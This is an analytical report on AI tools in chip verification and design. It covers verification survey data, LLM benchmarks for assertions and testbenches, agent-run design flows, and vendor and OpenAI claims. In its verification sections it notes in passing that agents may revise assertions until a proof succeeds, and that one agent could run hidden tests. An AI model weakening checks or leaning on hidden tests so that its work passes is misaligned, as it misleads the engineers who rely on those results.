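| 2026 | 5% | Most |

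The earlier figures come from Siemens EDA and from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The latest success rate is in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, a Siemens EDA post by Harry Foster, the company's chief verification scientist.

A change in sampling may explain part of the fall since 2022. Until 2022, Wilson recruited from industry lists, including members of Siemens's own training site. From 2024, it used a sample provider and screened people for relevant experience, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*. That account is hard to reconcile with Siemens EDA's 2024 *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report*, which describes a random sample from several industry lists, excluding Siemens's customer list.

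The 2024 and 2026 rounds are easier to compare. The 5% in 2026 is only 16 of 320 projects, but chance would rarely produce a fall from 14% to 5% in samples of this size. A different mix of projects could explain the fall, and the 2026 round had many people working on processors and AI accelerators. Foster writes that the study doesn't establish a cause. Logic errors are still a major reason for remaking a chip, but respondents also reported problems with firmware, power, clocking and security.

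AI tools are already common in hardware verification. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification*, 82.8% of participants report using AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0% call it broadly integrated. The definition of AI is wide enough to include older optimisation methods. Debugging, writing tests and analysing coverage are among the leading uses. Results still worsened in 2026 despite this widespread use, but that doesn't show that the tools fail, because the chips have changed too.

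### Aiming tests at uncovered cases

Coverage-directed test generation uses the list of empty coverage bins to decide what to try next. Older versions train a model on which inputs filled which bins, or mutate inputs that reached something new. A language model can instead read the code. If a branch runs only when a 16-bit address equals a certain number, the model can write a test with that number, while random testing would need 65,536 attempts on average.

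LLM4DV, one of the systems that Zheng and colleagues review, gives the model a sample of the empty bins, simulates the inputs it proposes, and reports which bins are still empty. It can also restart the conversation. This works well on small designs. Pinckney and colleagues note that Claude 3.5 Sonnet can reach close to 100% coverage on LLM4DV's benchmark.

VerilogReader first translates the simulator's coverage report into plain language. Its developers compared it with random testing and found that it did best on designs simple enough for the model to interpret and worse on larger state machines. Reaching a rare case in a large state machine may take dozens of inputs in the right order, so identifying the condition in the code isn't enough.

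Random testing is a weak baseline. Zheng and colleagues argue that researchers should also compare language models with constrained-random tests and with fuzzers, which mutate inputs. Structured Testbench Generation, a conventional method, derives tests from the circuit's structure. It was faster and more reliable than repeatedly prompting a language model.

### Writing testbenches and assertions

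Nvidia's CVDP benchmark includes three kinds of verification task as well as debugging. The table gives first-attempt scores from June 2025 on problems where the prompt contains everything the model needs.

| Task | Problems | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Best of eight configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write RTL from a specification (for comparison) | 78 | 48% | 48% |
| Write test inputs | 68 | 25% | 25% |
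| Write a checker | 53 | 6% | 11% |
| Write assertions | 68 | 19% | 23% |
| Find and fix a bug | 36 | 53% | 53% |

A checker has to determine the right output for every input, so writing one partly means implementing the specification a second time. But many failures were more basic, as models often wrote testbench code that wasn't valid SystemVerilog. Pinckney and colleagues suggest this may be partly because testbench code, unlike RTL, is written in a step-by-step style.

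Models have improved a lot since these scores were recorded. The tests for the three verification tasks need a commercial Cadence simulator, which makes them harder to rerun, and *ChipCraftBrain* (2026) left them out. Nvidia's later agent scored far higher on CVDP, but it could run the hidden tests, so its score doesn't measure how well a model writes a checker unaided.

Assertions can be scored more exactly. *FVEval* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gave models an English description and asked for the matching assertion. A formal tool then checked whether the model's assertion and an expert's each implied the other; if so, the two accept exactly the same behaviour. On 79 assertions written by experts, 91% of GPT-4o's answers were valid code, but only 46% were equivalent to the expert's. Another 13% got partial credit because the implication held in only one direction.

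Partial credit can be too lenient. One description asked for an assertion that an arbiter, a circuit that shares out access, is never on hold, busy or continuing a grant at the same time. The expert's version allows at most one of the three signals to be on. GPT-4o's version fails only if all three are on, so it would pass a faulty arbiter that is both busy and on hold.

In another case, the assertion had to check that data pushed into a queue eventually comes out. GPT-4o wrote `wr_push |-> ##[1:$] rd_pop`, where `$` means the wait has no upper limit. SystemVerilog treats this form as "weak", so an endless wait doesn't count as a failure. The assertion got partial credit, although it can never fail, even on a queue that loses all its data.

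Newer systems do better. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated SVA Generation with LLMs*, trained a model on pairs of descriptions and assertions and also scored it by formal equivalence. On the three harder levels of their benchmark, it beat the best general model by 17.5 to 26 percentage points. In *FVEval*'s hardest task, a model gets only the RTL and must suggest an assertion that a formal tool can prove. The best first-attempt scores in 2024 were 43% on state machines and 18% on arithmetic pipelines. Mashnoor, Kamali and Azar (2026) report 82% in *From Language to Logic* for an agent that gets up to three rounds of feedback from the formal tool. Because the agent had more attempts, the comparison doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

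An assertion that the tool can prove may still be nearly useless. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, a state machine in state 2 moves to state 0, 1 or 3 depending on its inputs. GPT-4o asserted only that the next state is 0, 1 or 3. The assertion holds for this design, but it would also hold for a broken design that always moves to state 0.

### Finding the cause of a failure

A large batch of tests can produce many failures with a single cause. Engineers group the failures by likely cause, then trace each group back to a line of code. That line may be in a different module from the visible error, and the fault may have occurred many clock cycles earlier. Zheng and colleagues review 25 papers on debugging, which deal mainly with tracing and repair.

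One of these systems, LiK, is a language model trained to locate faulty code. It found the fault on the first attempt 93% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4-Turbo on the same benchmark. LiK's developers then gave its answers to GPT-3.5 to write the repairs. GPT-3.5 fixed 59% of the bugs with these answers and 40% without them. Both runs used the same repair model, so the gain came from LiK's answers. Stronger repair models may benefit less from them.

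Repair also depends on what the specification contains. Qayyum and colleagues gave a model relevant passages from the specifications of three blocks in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. The model repaired all 25 planted bugs that didn't involve a constant and none of the five that did. It failed on those five because the specifications didn't contain the correct constants.

### Improving the solvers

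Many formal tools rely on SAT solvers. To compare two 64-bit adders, the tool gives the solver a formula stating that some output bit differs when both adders get the same inputs. If the solver shows that the formula can't be true, the adders agree on all 2^128 input pairs. The solver assigns values to variables, works out the consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. Its speed depends heavily on rules of thumb, such as how to choose the next variable, and language models have started to rewrite these rules.

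The best evidence is still Nvidia's SATLUTION project, but the competition formulas on which its solvers beat human-written ones come from many fields, so the gain on a particular chip could be larger or smaller. SAT solving is nevertheless one of the safer places to use AI-written code, because when a solver finds that a formula can't be true, it can output a proof that a small separate program can check. A faster solver would let engineers prove properties of larger blocks, but they would still need to check that they had written the right properties.

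### When one model writes the design and its tests

Suppose an architect writes in a specification that an alarm goes off "after ten ticks", meaning that ten full ticks pass and the alarm sounds on the eleventh. A language model designs the timer to sound the alarm on the tenth tick and writes a test with an assertion based on the same misreading. The test passes, coverage is complete, and a formal tool can prove that the timer matches the assertion, even though the alarm sounds one tick early.

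Companies usually have different people write the design and the tests, partly to catch misread requirements. Suppose a designer misreads 5% of a block's 400 requirements, or 20. If a separate tester independently misreads 5%, the tests will miss about one of the designer's 20 mistakes. If one model writes both the design and the tests and repeats every misreading, the tests will miss all 20.

*FVEval* provides some evidence on how often a model repeats its failures. GPT-4o wrote an equivalent assertion 46% of the time in one attempt. If its errors were independent across attempts, at least one of five attempts should succeed about 95% of the time, but the measured figure was 47%. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 29% to 44%, when independent errors would have given 82%. Some descriptions are ambiguous or hard, and separate human engineers would also tend to fail on the same ones. The experiment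 also compares assertions with each other, not with a design. Still, asking the same model again is a poor substitute for a second reader.

Tests written from the RTL can miss bugs in it. Zheng and colleagues distinguish between assertions written from the specification alone and those written with access to the RTL. The RTL supplies exact signal names and timing, which makes the assertions more likely to run. But if the RTL is wrong, the model may copy the error into an assertion, and the formal tool will then prove that the faulty design satisfies it. Agents that revise an assertion until the proof succeeds are especially prone to this.

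### Keeping the tests independent

One remedy is an independent reference model, a program that computes the expected outputs. AutoBench, a system for generating testbenches, has the language model write its checker in Python, which language models tend to write better than Verilog. This should reduce coding errors, but the same model still interprets the specification, so the Python checker could repeat the misreading that puts the alarm on the tenth tick. A reference written by other people, such as the instruction-set simulator that CPU-Eval uses for processors, is a much stronger check. A reference written by a second language model from another company falls between the two, since models trained on similar text may share misreadings.

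When a team asks a model to make a working block smaller or faster, formal equivalence checking against the old version removes most of the doubt about whether the new one is correct. The dataset *EquivSVA* (2026) uses equivalence to test assertions, checking each one against several equivalent implementations. An assertion that fails on one of them probably depends on a detail of the code that the specification doesn't require.

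Mutation testing is good at exposing weak assertions like the one about the state machine, but it doesn't help when the model has misread what the architect wanted. A mutation that changes the timer from ten ticks to eleven produces the design the architect wanted, but the model's test rejects it and the mutation score goes up.

Someone who knows what the chip is for therefore has to check the model's reading of the specification. SuperSAGA makes this easier by having people review the verification plan before agents write any assertions, and an earlier method does so by translating each assertion back into English for comparison with the original sentence. An architect can read "the alarm sounds on the tenth tick" in a few seconds, while finding the same mistake in the RTL could take much longer. However, people can review only the requirements that someone has stated. Siemens EDA's *Five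 Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that some interactions between hardware, firmware and power management may not be written down until engineers first switch on the finished chip.

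## Trials of agents that run the whole design flow

Most benchmarks test language models on one step of chip design and give them correct inputs for that step. An agent that takes a design from specification to layout has to build on its own earlier work, including any mistakes. RTL that produces a slow circuit may look fine until the wires are routed, and the agent then has to decide whether to rewrite the code or change the layout tool's settings.

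### The agent loop

The agent reads the specification, writes RTL and tests, and runs a simulator. When a test fails, it reads the log, edits the code and tries again. Once the tests pass, it runs synthesis, placement and routing, reads the timing, power and area reports, and changes the code or the tools' settings. The loop ends when the layout meets its targets or the budget runs out.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *CLOSER-Bench* that a simulation takes seconds and synthesis takes minutes, while placement and routing can take tens of minutes. Negative slack after routing can come from the structure of the RTL, a wrong timing constraint, badly placed macros or a tool setting. The timing report shows which path is late but not which of these to change.

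Hsu (2026) describes such a failure in *From Natural Language to a 1.55GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7*. Hsu, an independent researcher, used Claude models to design a small processor for RISC-V, a free and open instruction set. The processor works on up to five instructions at once, each at a different stage. When an instruction needs a result that an earlier one has just computed, the processor forwards the result straight to the arithmetic unit. It detects this need by comparing the register the earlier instruction will write with the registers the current one reads.

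At a clock period of 676 picoseconds, the layout met its timing target with 9 picoseconds to spare. The agent then reran the flow at 640 picoseconds, and 27 paths were late, the worst by 6.65 picoseconds. The timing report showed that the delay came from the forwarding comparison, whose result passes through a buffer that drives 66 other inputs. The layout tool had already resized the gates on this path, so only a change to the RTL could make it much faster. The agent could have added a second copy of the register, so each copy drove fewer gates, or moved the comparison one stage earlier. Either change would have meant repeating the simulations, synthesis and layout. Hsu had ruled out RTL changes for this run, so the loop stopped. The shortest workable period was 640 + 6.65 = 646.65 picoseconds, or about 1.55 GHz.

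### Chip-Chat

In 2023, a person still had to guide every step. *Chip-Chat* (Blocklove, Garg and colleagues, 2023) paired an experienced hardware engineer with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window. Together they designed an 8-bit processor with 24 instructions and 17 bytes of memory. GPT-4 wrote all of the Verilog and most of the specification. The engineer chose the topics, copied information from one conversation to the next because the model could handle only a limited amount of text, and wrote the wrapper that connects the processor to the rest of the chip.

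The design took 125 messages, and the engineer asked GPT-4 to redo answers another 65 times. OpenAI allowed 25 messages every three hours at the time, so these 190 requests amounted to 22.8 hours of access. GPT-4 was much worse at verification than at design. Many of its testbenches didn't compile, and the engineer wrote the programs that tested the processor.

The team sent the design for manufacture in a 130-nanometre process through Tiny Tapeout. Team member Hammond Pearce then designed a successor, QTcore-C1, in the same way. According to its project page at Efabless, a chip-making platform, GPT-4 again wrote all the functional Verilog apart from the wrapper, and Pearce wrote the testbenches. NYU Tandon's *ChipChat* (2024) reports that the team had a chip fabricated and won Efabless's contest for AI-generated designs. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT designed a processor, and it has been successfully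 fabricated* includes a video of QTcore-C1 running a Christmas light display. The chip works and a language model wrote its RTL, but it is a very simple processor that a person tested.

In a December 2025 survey, Zang and colleagues rank systems by how much they do without people. At level 3, agents carry out tasks while a person monitors them, and at level 4, AI drives the whole flow. Chip-Chat falls short of level 3 because the engineer directed the work message by message. At the time of the survey, no language-model agent had taped out an industrial-grade chip without human help.

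### Design Conductor

Three months later, the company Verkor reported a result close to level 4, though on a small design. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes a system of agents that designed a RISC-V processor from a 219-word requirements document. The requirements were a five-stage processor with multiplication, an average of at most 1.5 clock ticks per instruction, and a clock rate of 1.6 GHz. The agents also had the instruction-set manuals, a compiler and Spike, a program that simulates RISC-V processors. They laid out the processor with OpenROAD, using ASAP7, the academic 7-nanometre process from the AlphaChip tests.

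In 12 hours the system produced finished layouts for several versions of the processor, each about 70 micrometres square. The clock rate was 1.48 GHz, 7.5% below the target. Verkor stopped the run after a set number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Krishna and colleagues don't name the models or give the cost, but they write that such a system must keep working through "many tens of billions" of tokens.

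The main functional check compared the processor's register writes and memory accesses with Spike's. In one test, the third register write should have gone to register 2 but went to register 5. An agent converted the simulator's record of every signal into a table and wrote a Python script to find the mismatch. It then traced the fault to a jump instruction. The processor had already fetched the instruction after the jump and failed to cancel it. The agents fixed such bugs until all the test programs passed, and only then started on timing.

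The agents often needed a timing report to recognise that a design was slow. Early versions of the design had forwarding paths that were far too long. Once, the system started adding pipeline stages without looking for a simpler fix. Another time, it treated the circuit like a program and assumed that fewer dependent lines of code would make it faster. The requirements document was short, but an expert had chosen its contents carefully. Without the limit on clock cycles per instruction, the system sometimes produced a much slower processor.

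The finished processor scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard benchmark for small processors. Krishna and colleagues compare it to Intel's Celeron SU2300, which is about 15 years old and ran at 1.2 GHz, so the new processor needed a 23% faster clock for a similar score. The layout doesn't include the caches, so the score also depends on how the simulation modelled memory. The paper's title includes "Linux-capable", but the reported tests are CoreMark and other small programs, and the requirements document lists no interrupt inputs, which an operating system normally needs. The processor has not been manufactured, and no factory uses ASAP7, the process it was designed for.

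Hsu's experiment makes Verkor's result more believable and less remarkable. Hsu used one workstation and publicly available Claude models, and the first layout on ASAP7, the same process Verkor used, reached 1.50 GHz. The four runs, two of them on an older process, together took 2 hours and 34 minutes and used $9.80 worth of tokens. Hsu's processor had no multiplier, and the agent started from an OpenROAD configuration for a similar RISC-V core. Even so, about 1.5 GHz seems fairly easy to reach for this kind of core on ASAP7.

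### Later demonstrations

Some people in the industry objected that the models behind Design Conductor had probably seen open-source RISC-V processors in training. Krishna and colleagues call this point "specious", but their next project is a better answer because they knew of no existing hardware for the task. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that a new version of the system built an accelerator for TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data that a language model stores about earlier text. The project took about 80 hours and used 12 times as many tokens as the processor project.

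The result was a layout for an FPGA with a 125 MHz clock. The system tested the design in simulation with data from a small language model, but the server had capacity for a full run on only 64 tokens of text. Verification was also harder than for the processor, because the hardware's arithmetic differed slightly from the software reference. The system had to trace each discrepancy to its cause to tell harmless rounding from bugs. Most were rounding, but one came from a faulty formula in the unit that computes exponentials. Krishna and colleagues say human review is now the main bottleneck.

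*ChipOmni* (November 2026) describes an agent that took another five-stage RISC-V processor from specification to a layout that passed physical sign-off, without human help after the start. The target clock speed was only 25 MHz, which gives signals 40 nanoseconds per cycle. The slowest path had 23.92 nanoseconds to spare, so the run barely tested the agent's ability to fix timing.

In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person kept more control, and the processors ran on real hardware. The person set the goals, suggested features such as handling several instructions at once, approved the work and decided when to stop, while the agents wrote the RTL. This is closer to level 3. The agents' records list 115 simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and four runs on a circuit board, which shows how they used less demanding tests to filter out bad designs before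 running more demanding ones.

### From single successes to success rates

One success proves that a task is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed again, especially if the developers tried several times and published the best result. An agent that succeeds in one of five attempts on average has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Only repeated trials can show how often an agent fails, which designs it fails on, and how much the failures add to the cost.

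Hsu mentions an earlier set of ten runs, which averaged 2.8 RTL bugs each and all ended in a layout with no rule violations. Ten successes out of ten are much better evidence than a single success, although an agent with a 75% success rate would succeed in all ten runs about one time in 18. The runs also don't show how the agent would do on other kinds of design.

### Tests with commercial tools

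*Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on a narrower task. They received the finished RTL of PicoRV32, a small open-source processor, and had to take it through synthesis, layout and late repairs with commercial tools. The study compared three agent architectures and four models at two timing targets. It measured how many stages the agents completed, the quality of the designs, and how that quality compared with running time and cost.

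Some agents had EDA skills, which are instructions and often ready-made scripts for particular tasks. The skills helped with individual steps, but agents that had them still didn't finish the flow reliably. Many layout failures came from small mismatches with the tools. For example, a command in Tcl, the scripting language that controls most EDA software, may work in one version or mode of a tool but not in another. Agents that got about equally far differed by up to 141 times in cost-efficiency, so comparing completion rates alone could miss a large difference in value.

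Deng and colleagues conclude that agents need better tool interfaces as well as stronger models. Some of them had already built such an interface, *FluxEDA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2026), so they have some interest in this conclusion. But other researchers agree. Ghose, Kahng and Pramanik (2026) write in *Special Research Session* that the remaining obstacles lie mainly in building systems around the models, including their memory and verification. Wang, Tanaka and colleagues at the Institute of Science Tokyo write in *AI-Driven Portable Digital Design Flow* that language models can't yet reliably run the long path from RTL to layout, so their flow puts the commercial tools behind separate skills.

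*PDAGENT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for each stage of layout. Ten of its 353 tasks are complete layouts, done with Cadence's layout tool in a real 28-nanometre process from the manufacturer TSMC. The designs range from 176 to 1.5 million cells. All the full-flow agents used GPT-5-mini, a small model.

Agents that could consult manuals and guidebooks but had no skills failed early. They set up only three of the ten designs correctly, produced a usable floorplan for fewer than half, and made a faulty power grid, with missing rings or unconnected wires, for at least nine. With skills based on the knowledge of senior engineers, the agents took all ten designs through routing. The table shows how many of the ten met their timing target and how many had no violations of the layout rules.

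| After this stage | Met timing | No rule violations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Clock tree and repairs | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| Routing | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Final repairs | 9 | 7 | 6 |

Nine designs looked clean before routing, but only two did afterwards. The agents repaired four more. The other three, which were the largest, still had 19, 85 and 125 rule violations. The tenth design, a controller with only 368 cells, missed its timing target by 0.09 nanoseconds. The benchmark doesn't check that the layout still matches the netlist, so even the six clean designs were not ready to manufacture.

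These results are more encouraging about skills than those of Deng and colleagues, probably because the skills included working scripts for this exact process and tool. Li and colleagues didn't run the engineers' scripts without an agent, so it is hard to tell how much the agents contributed.

The scripts were useful, because even strong models struggled to write their own. GPT-5.5 got 42% of the scripts for Cadence's tool and 46% of those for a Synopsys tool right on the first attempt. In 48 of its 52 failures with Cadence's tool, it chose roughly the right commands but got an option, a value or a step wrong. For example, it wrote `-follow core` where the reference script had `-around core`. A good manual lookup or a clear error message might fix many such mistakes, but a single mistake can stop the whole flow.

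Verification tasks can also separate agents that otherwise seem equally good. Zhou and colleagues asked three agents to repair a circuit that converts data from 64 to 128 bits wide, and each succeeded twice. They then asked each agent to write a testbench for the same kind of circuit and ran the testbenches on the correct circuit and 17 faulty versions. The testbench from an agent with GPT-5.6 caught all 17 faults, another caught one, and the third rejected the correct circuit. Each agent had only one attempt at this task, so the ranking is uncertain. When the paper was published, Zhou and colleagues had not yet run the benchmark's main experiment, which will test whether agents that can handle RTL and layout separately can also handle them together.

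### Why small open designs are easier

OpenROAD's code and example scripts are public, so models have probably seen many of them in training, and anyone can give an agent a version that won't change during the run. Much less material on commercial tools is public, which probably explains many of the errors in Tcl scripts.

Small designs also allow many attempts. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, OpenROAD took PicoRV32 through the whole flow in 18 minutes, and their largest planned budget allows 20 placement-and-routing runs in 24 hours. If one run took three days, as it can on a large commercial block, 20 runs would take two months. An agent that learns mostly by trying things and reading reports would then lose much of its advantage.

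An academic process is also easier to design for. A leading-edge factory has far more layout rules and rejects designs that break them, and a design's timing must hold across many combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation. Zhou and colleagues warn that even on the open 130-nanometre process, which a factory does use, open-source flows don't represent commercial sign-off.

Another advantage of RISC-V processors is that Spike serves as an independent reference model. A company designing a new kind of chip usually has to write its own reference model, and a missed bug could be expensive. Krishna and colleagues cite an estimate of over $30 million for one set of masks in a 2-nanometre process.

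In the first Design Conductor paper, Krishna and colleagues predict that teams using such systems will tape out the most complex chips in three to six months, compared with 18 to 36 months today. They say the system also fixed bugs and timing problems in a much more complex 13-stage processor, but they give no measurements for it. The forecast is therefore based mostly on a processor core without caches, whereas a complete chip also needs memories, external connections, packaging and cooling.

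## What tool vendors and chipmakers report from commercial use

Chip companies have used machine learning on commercial designs for several years, and many of those designs are far larger than the processor cores in most trials of AI agents. The public evidence comes mainly from press releases, conference talks and interviews. Companies choose which successes to announce, and they rarely have a second team design the same chip without the new tool. How useful these reports are therefore depends mostly on whether they give a baseline and how hard it was to beat.

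### Tuning the settings of a design flow

Synopsys announced DSO.ai in March 2020 and has said that AlphaGo inspired it. DSO.ai chooses settings for the conventional tools that place cells and draw wires. These settings include the shape of the block, the structure of the clock tree and the parameters of the optimiser.

Ten settings with four options each allow 4^10, or about a million, combinations. A program limited to 90 runs can try fewer than one in 10,000 of them, so it has to use the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. If the first ten runs show that packing the cells densely saves power but makes signals on some paths arrive late, the next ten might keep the dense packing and vary the clock tree. In reinforcement learning terms, the action is a choice of settings, and the reward is a score based on the timing, power and area of the resulting layout.

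In the talk *Use of AI/ML in Electronic Design Automation and Engineering Simulation*, Synopsys executive Banerjee (2026) gives two examples involving a RISC-V processor core, first at 5 nanometres and then in a 4-nanometre version with 10% less area.

| Version | Clock rate (GHz) | Power (mW) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nm, target | 1.95 | 30 |
| 5 nm, reference flow as supplied | 1.75 | 29.8 |
| 5 nm, DSO.ai after 90 runs in two days | 1.95 | 27.9 |
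| 4 nm, target | 2.1 | 30 |
| 4 nm, reference flow as supplied | 1.85 | 28.4 |
| 4 nm, DSO.ai after 15 runs in one day | 2.15 | 29.4 |

At 5 nanometres, DSO.ai's version ran 11% faster than the reference version and drew 6% less power, or about 16% less energy per clock cycle. That is a useful gain, but the reference version used the tool's default settings, which are a weak baseline. Ghose, Kahng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AI for Physical Design R&D* that commercial tools have to suit a wide variety of chips, so the defaults are unlikely to be the best for any one of them.

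The best of 90 attempts will also usually beat a single attempt, even without any learning. If the settings made no difference and power varied randomly by 1% between runs, the best of 90 runs would still use about 2.5% less than the average. The company can manufacture that layout, so the saving is real, but finding it doesn't require AI. A comparison with 90 randomly chosen settings would show how much the learning added.

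Another of Banerjee's examples has a better baseline, because engineers had already spent months and hundreds of trials tuning the design for low leakage, the power that gates lose even when they aren't switching. DSO.ai found a version with 30% less leakage. If leakage made up a fifth of the chip's power, total power would fall by 6%. Banerjee doesn't name the customer.

The talk also gives no figure for the computing used. As a rough estimate, if each of the 90 runs took six hours on 16 processor cores, the search would use 8,640 core-hours, with 11 or 12 runs going at once. The 5-nanometre core covers only about 0.11 square millimetres. If a large block took three days per run, 90 runs would keep ten machines busy for 27 days.

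Banerjee also lists customers' gains, including 12% less area, 25% lower power and a 4.5% higher clock rate. The slides identify these customers only by the type of chip and give no baselines. Another slide gives the reduction in total power as "up to 12%", so the 25% may refer to only one kind of power, but readers can't check this.

Cadence's rival product, Cerebrus, dates from 2021. According to youngju.dev (2026), the user supplies RTL, and a reinforcement-learning agent runs Cadence's tools for synthesis, layout and timing analysis in search of better PPA.

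### Why tuning is easier than replacing the algorithms

Ghose and colleagues use the term "flow-level agent" for a program that tunes settings, because it treats each tool as a black box. A code-level agent changes a tool's algorithms, as Yu and Ren's agents did with ABC.

Tuning is easier for machine learning than placement. A tuner makes a few dozen choices per run and then measures the result. It can start a new search for each design, so it doesn't have to generalise from earlier chips. If it chooses badly, the company loses one run, and the conventional tools still check the layout against the factory's rules. A learned placement algorithm has to arrange hundreds of components quickly and well on a circuit it has never seen. AlphaChip attempts this for macros, and on public designs it mostly did worse than simulated annealing.

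But a tuner can find only layouts that the existing tools can produce. In Yu and Ren's experiment, new code for simplifying and mapping the logic more than doubled the gain from better command ordering alone.

Synopsys has also tried machine learning inside its tools. *Reinforcement Learning-Driven Optimization for Superior Performance, Power and Productivity in Chip Design* (Andersen, 2022) describes models already in production that predict whether a layout will be routable. In 2023, Synopsys and Georgia Tech engineers won a best-paper award for RL-CCD, which applies reinforcement learning to a core step that adjusts the clock and the logic together, though the award doesn't show that customers benefit. Slides from Synopsys (2025) describe a more modest use, in which the software runs a small sample of a step, learns from it and sets the parameters for the rest, while the conventional solver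 still does the placement.

Ghose and colleagues judge that most machine learning in EDA has so far shortened design time incrementally. They expect larger gains from agents that rewrite algorithms, first in open-source tools, because outsiders can't edit the vendors' code.

### The agents of 2026

In 2026, the three large vendors began selling or demonstrating agents that run their tools for long periods. Downing (2026), in *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*, notes that the vendors mean different things by "autonomous" and that older tools still check all the agents' work.

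Synopsys has a five-level scale for AgentEngineer, its family of agents. At level 1, engineers do all the work with help from an assistant. The AI takes over simple actions at level 2, complex actions at level 3 and the optimisation of individual steps at level 4. At level 5, engineers only specify the outcome they want. Banerjee presented this scale in March 2026 as a direction for the company's products.

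By July, Synopsys was demonstrating agents for verification and thermal simulation that it called fully autonomous, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Synopsys showcases NVIDIA collaboration* (2026). Futurum's *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC* (2026) reports the company's claim that its verification agent reaches validated RTL up to 50 times faster. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese analysis for investors, puts RTL coding and verification at 12 to 14 months of a two-year project. A 50-fold speed-up would cut 13 months to about eight days, so the figure more likely describes a best case on a single block than a whole project.

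In September, Synopsys introduced Autopilot, a platform with seven specialised agents that can work alongside a customer's own models and agents. It was due to become generally available by the end of 2026, according to Downing (2026) in *Synopsys debuts Autopilot platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*.

Siemens' *Self-verifying, long-running EDA AI agents that engineers can trust* (2026) describes agents that decide what to do next but have the result of each step checked by Siemens' conventional engines before they continue. This is safer than having the language model judge its own work, which is what "self-verifying" suggests.

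Its main example is library characterisation. Before a synthesis tool can use a standard cell, engineers need to know how fast the cell switches and how much power it draws at many combinations of temperature, voltage and manufacturing variation. In the demonstration, the user asks the agent to characterise the libraries and fix any problems, then adds, "I am going to bed and will not be available to answer any questions." Siemens claims that the agent cuts setup from hours to minutes and the whole job from weeks to days.

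This task suits an agent well because a circuit simulator can calculate the right delay for any cell, while new RTL often has no such reference. An agent could still skip a combination of conditions, and the simulator wouldn't reveal the omission unless something also checked the list of conditions. Siemens says its agents are running in production but names no customer, and a product marketing manager wrote the account.

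Cadence's agents include ChipStack and AuraStack. Futurum describes AuraStack as completing a range that extends from the chip to the whole electronic system.

### A model trained to use Synopsys's tools

Most of these agents connect EDA software to a general language model whose information about the software comes mainly from documentation. On 30 September 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced that it would develop GPT-Synopsys, a model trained to operate Synopsys's tools, with OpenAI. OpenAI will license the tools for this purpose, and the two companies will share the revenue, according to the press release *OpenAI and Synopsys Announce GPT-Synopsys*, carried by Design & Reuse.

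An engineer will give the model a goal, such as meeting a timing target. Agents will then run the tools, read the results and change the design until they have something for the engineer to review. OpenAI will host the model, and customers will buy it bundled with computing power and tool licences.

Training on the tools addresses a known weakness. In *PDAGENT-BENCH*, GPT-5.5 wrote fewer than half of the scripts for a Synopsys tool correctly on the first attempt. Every run of a real tool also produces measurements that can serve as a reward in training. Finding realistic designs to practise on may be harder. Huxiu notes that most design experience and feedback from manufactured chips stays inside chip companies, and the press release promises that customers' data won't be used to train the model.

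The companies have published no results from GPT-Synopsys. They say only that early work with leading semiconductor customers is under way.

### OpenAI and Broadcom's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, an accelerator for running language models. OpenAI (2026) said in June that the chip had gone from "initial design" to tape-out in nine months, which the company believes is the fastest development of any high-performance chip of this kind.

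Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) give a longer timeline in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis. They say design work began in mid-2024 and tape-out came in November 2025, about 16 months after the first hiring. If both accounts are right, OpenAI started counting around February 2025 and left out roughly the first seven months of the project.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| First hiring to tape-out | About 16 months |
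| "Initial design" to tape-out | Nine months |
| Tape-out to first published results (August 2026) | Nine months |
| Tape-out to planned first deployment (end of 2026) | About 13 months |
| Tape-out to the bulk of planned production (late 2027) | About two years |

The starting point of the count matters because accelerator teams make many of their most important decisions before they write RTL. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI cut typical timelines in half. Huxiu gives the usual time as 18 to 24 months. Nine months is 2 to 2.7 times as fast as that, but 16 months is only 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast. It isn't clear which count matches how the industry measures its usual time.

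OpenAI did the core design of Jalapeño, while Broadcom contributed knowledge of connectivity and other areas, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026). OpenAI also credits Broadcom with the networking technology and the "silicon implementation", which normally means turning the design into a layout ready for manufacture. Celestica worked on the boards and racks. Broadcom had long experience in its part of the work, so a new team using AI without such a partner would not achieve the same schedule.

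OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's models helped engineers explore possible implementations, shortened the cycle of changing and checking the design, and optimised arithmetic circuits. Shan and colleagues report OpenAI's claim that AI reduced the area of the matrix engines by 10% and of another set of arithmetic units by 8%. If the matrix engines took up 30% of the main die, shrinking them by 10% would free 3% of it.

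Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's models took weeks off the chip's schedule by searching for better versions of components that engineers had already optimised (*Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, 2026). Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations* adds that human experts had expected many of the improvements, but that finding about twenty of them would have taken another month.

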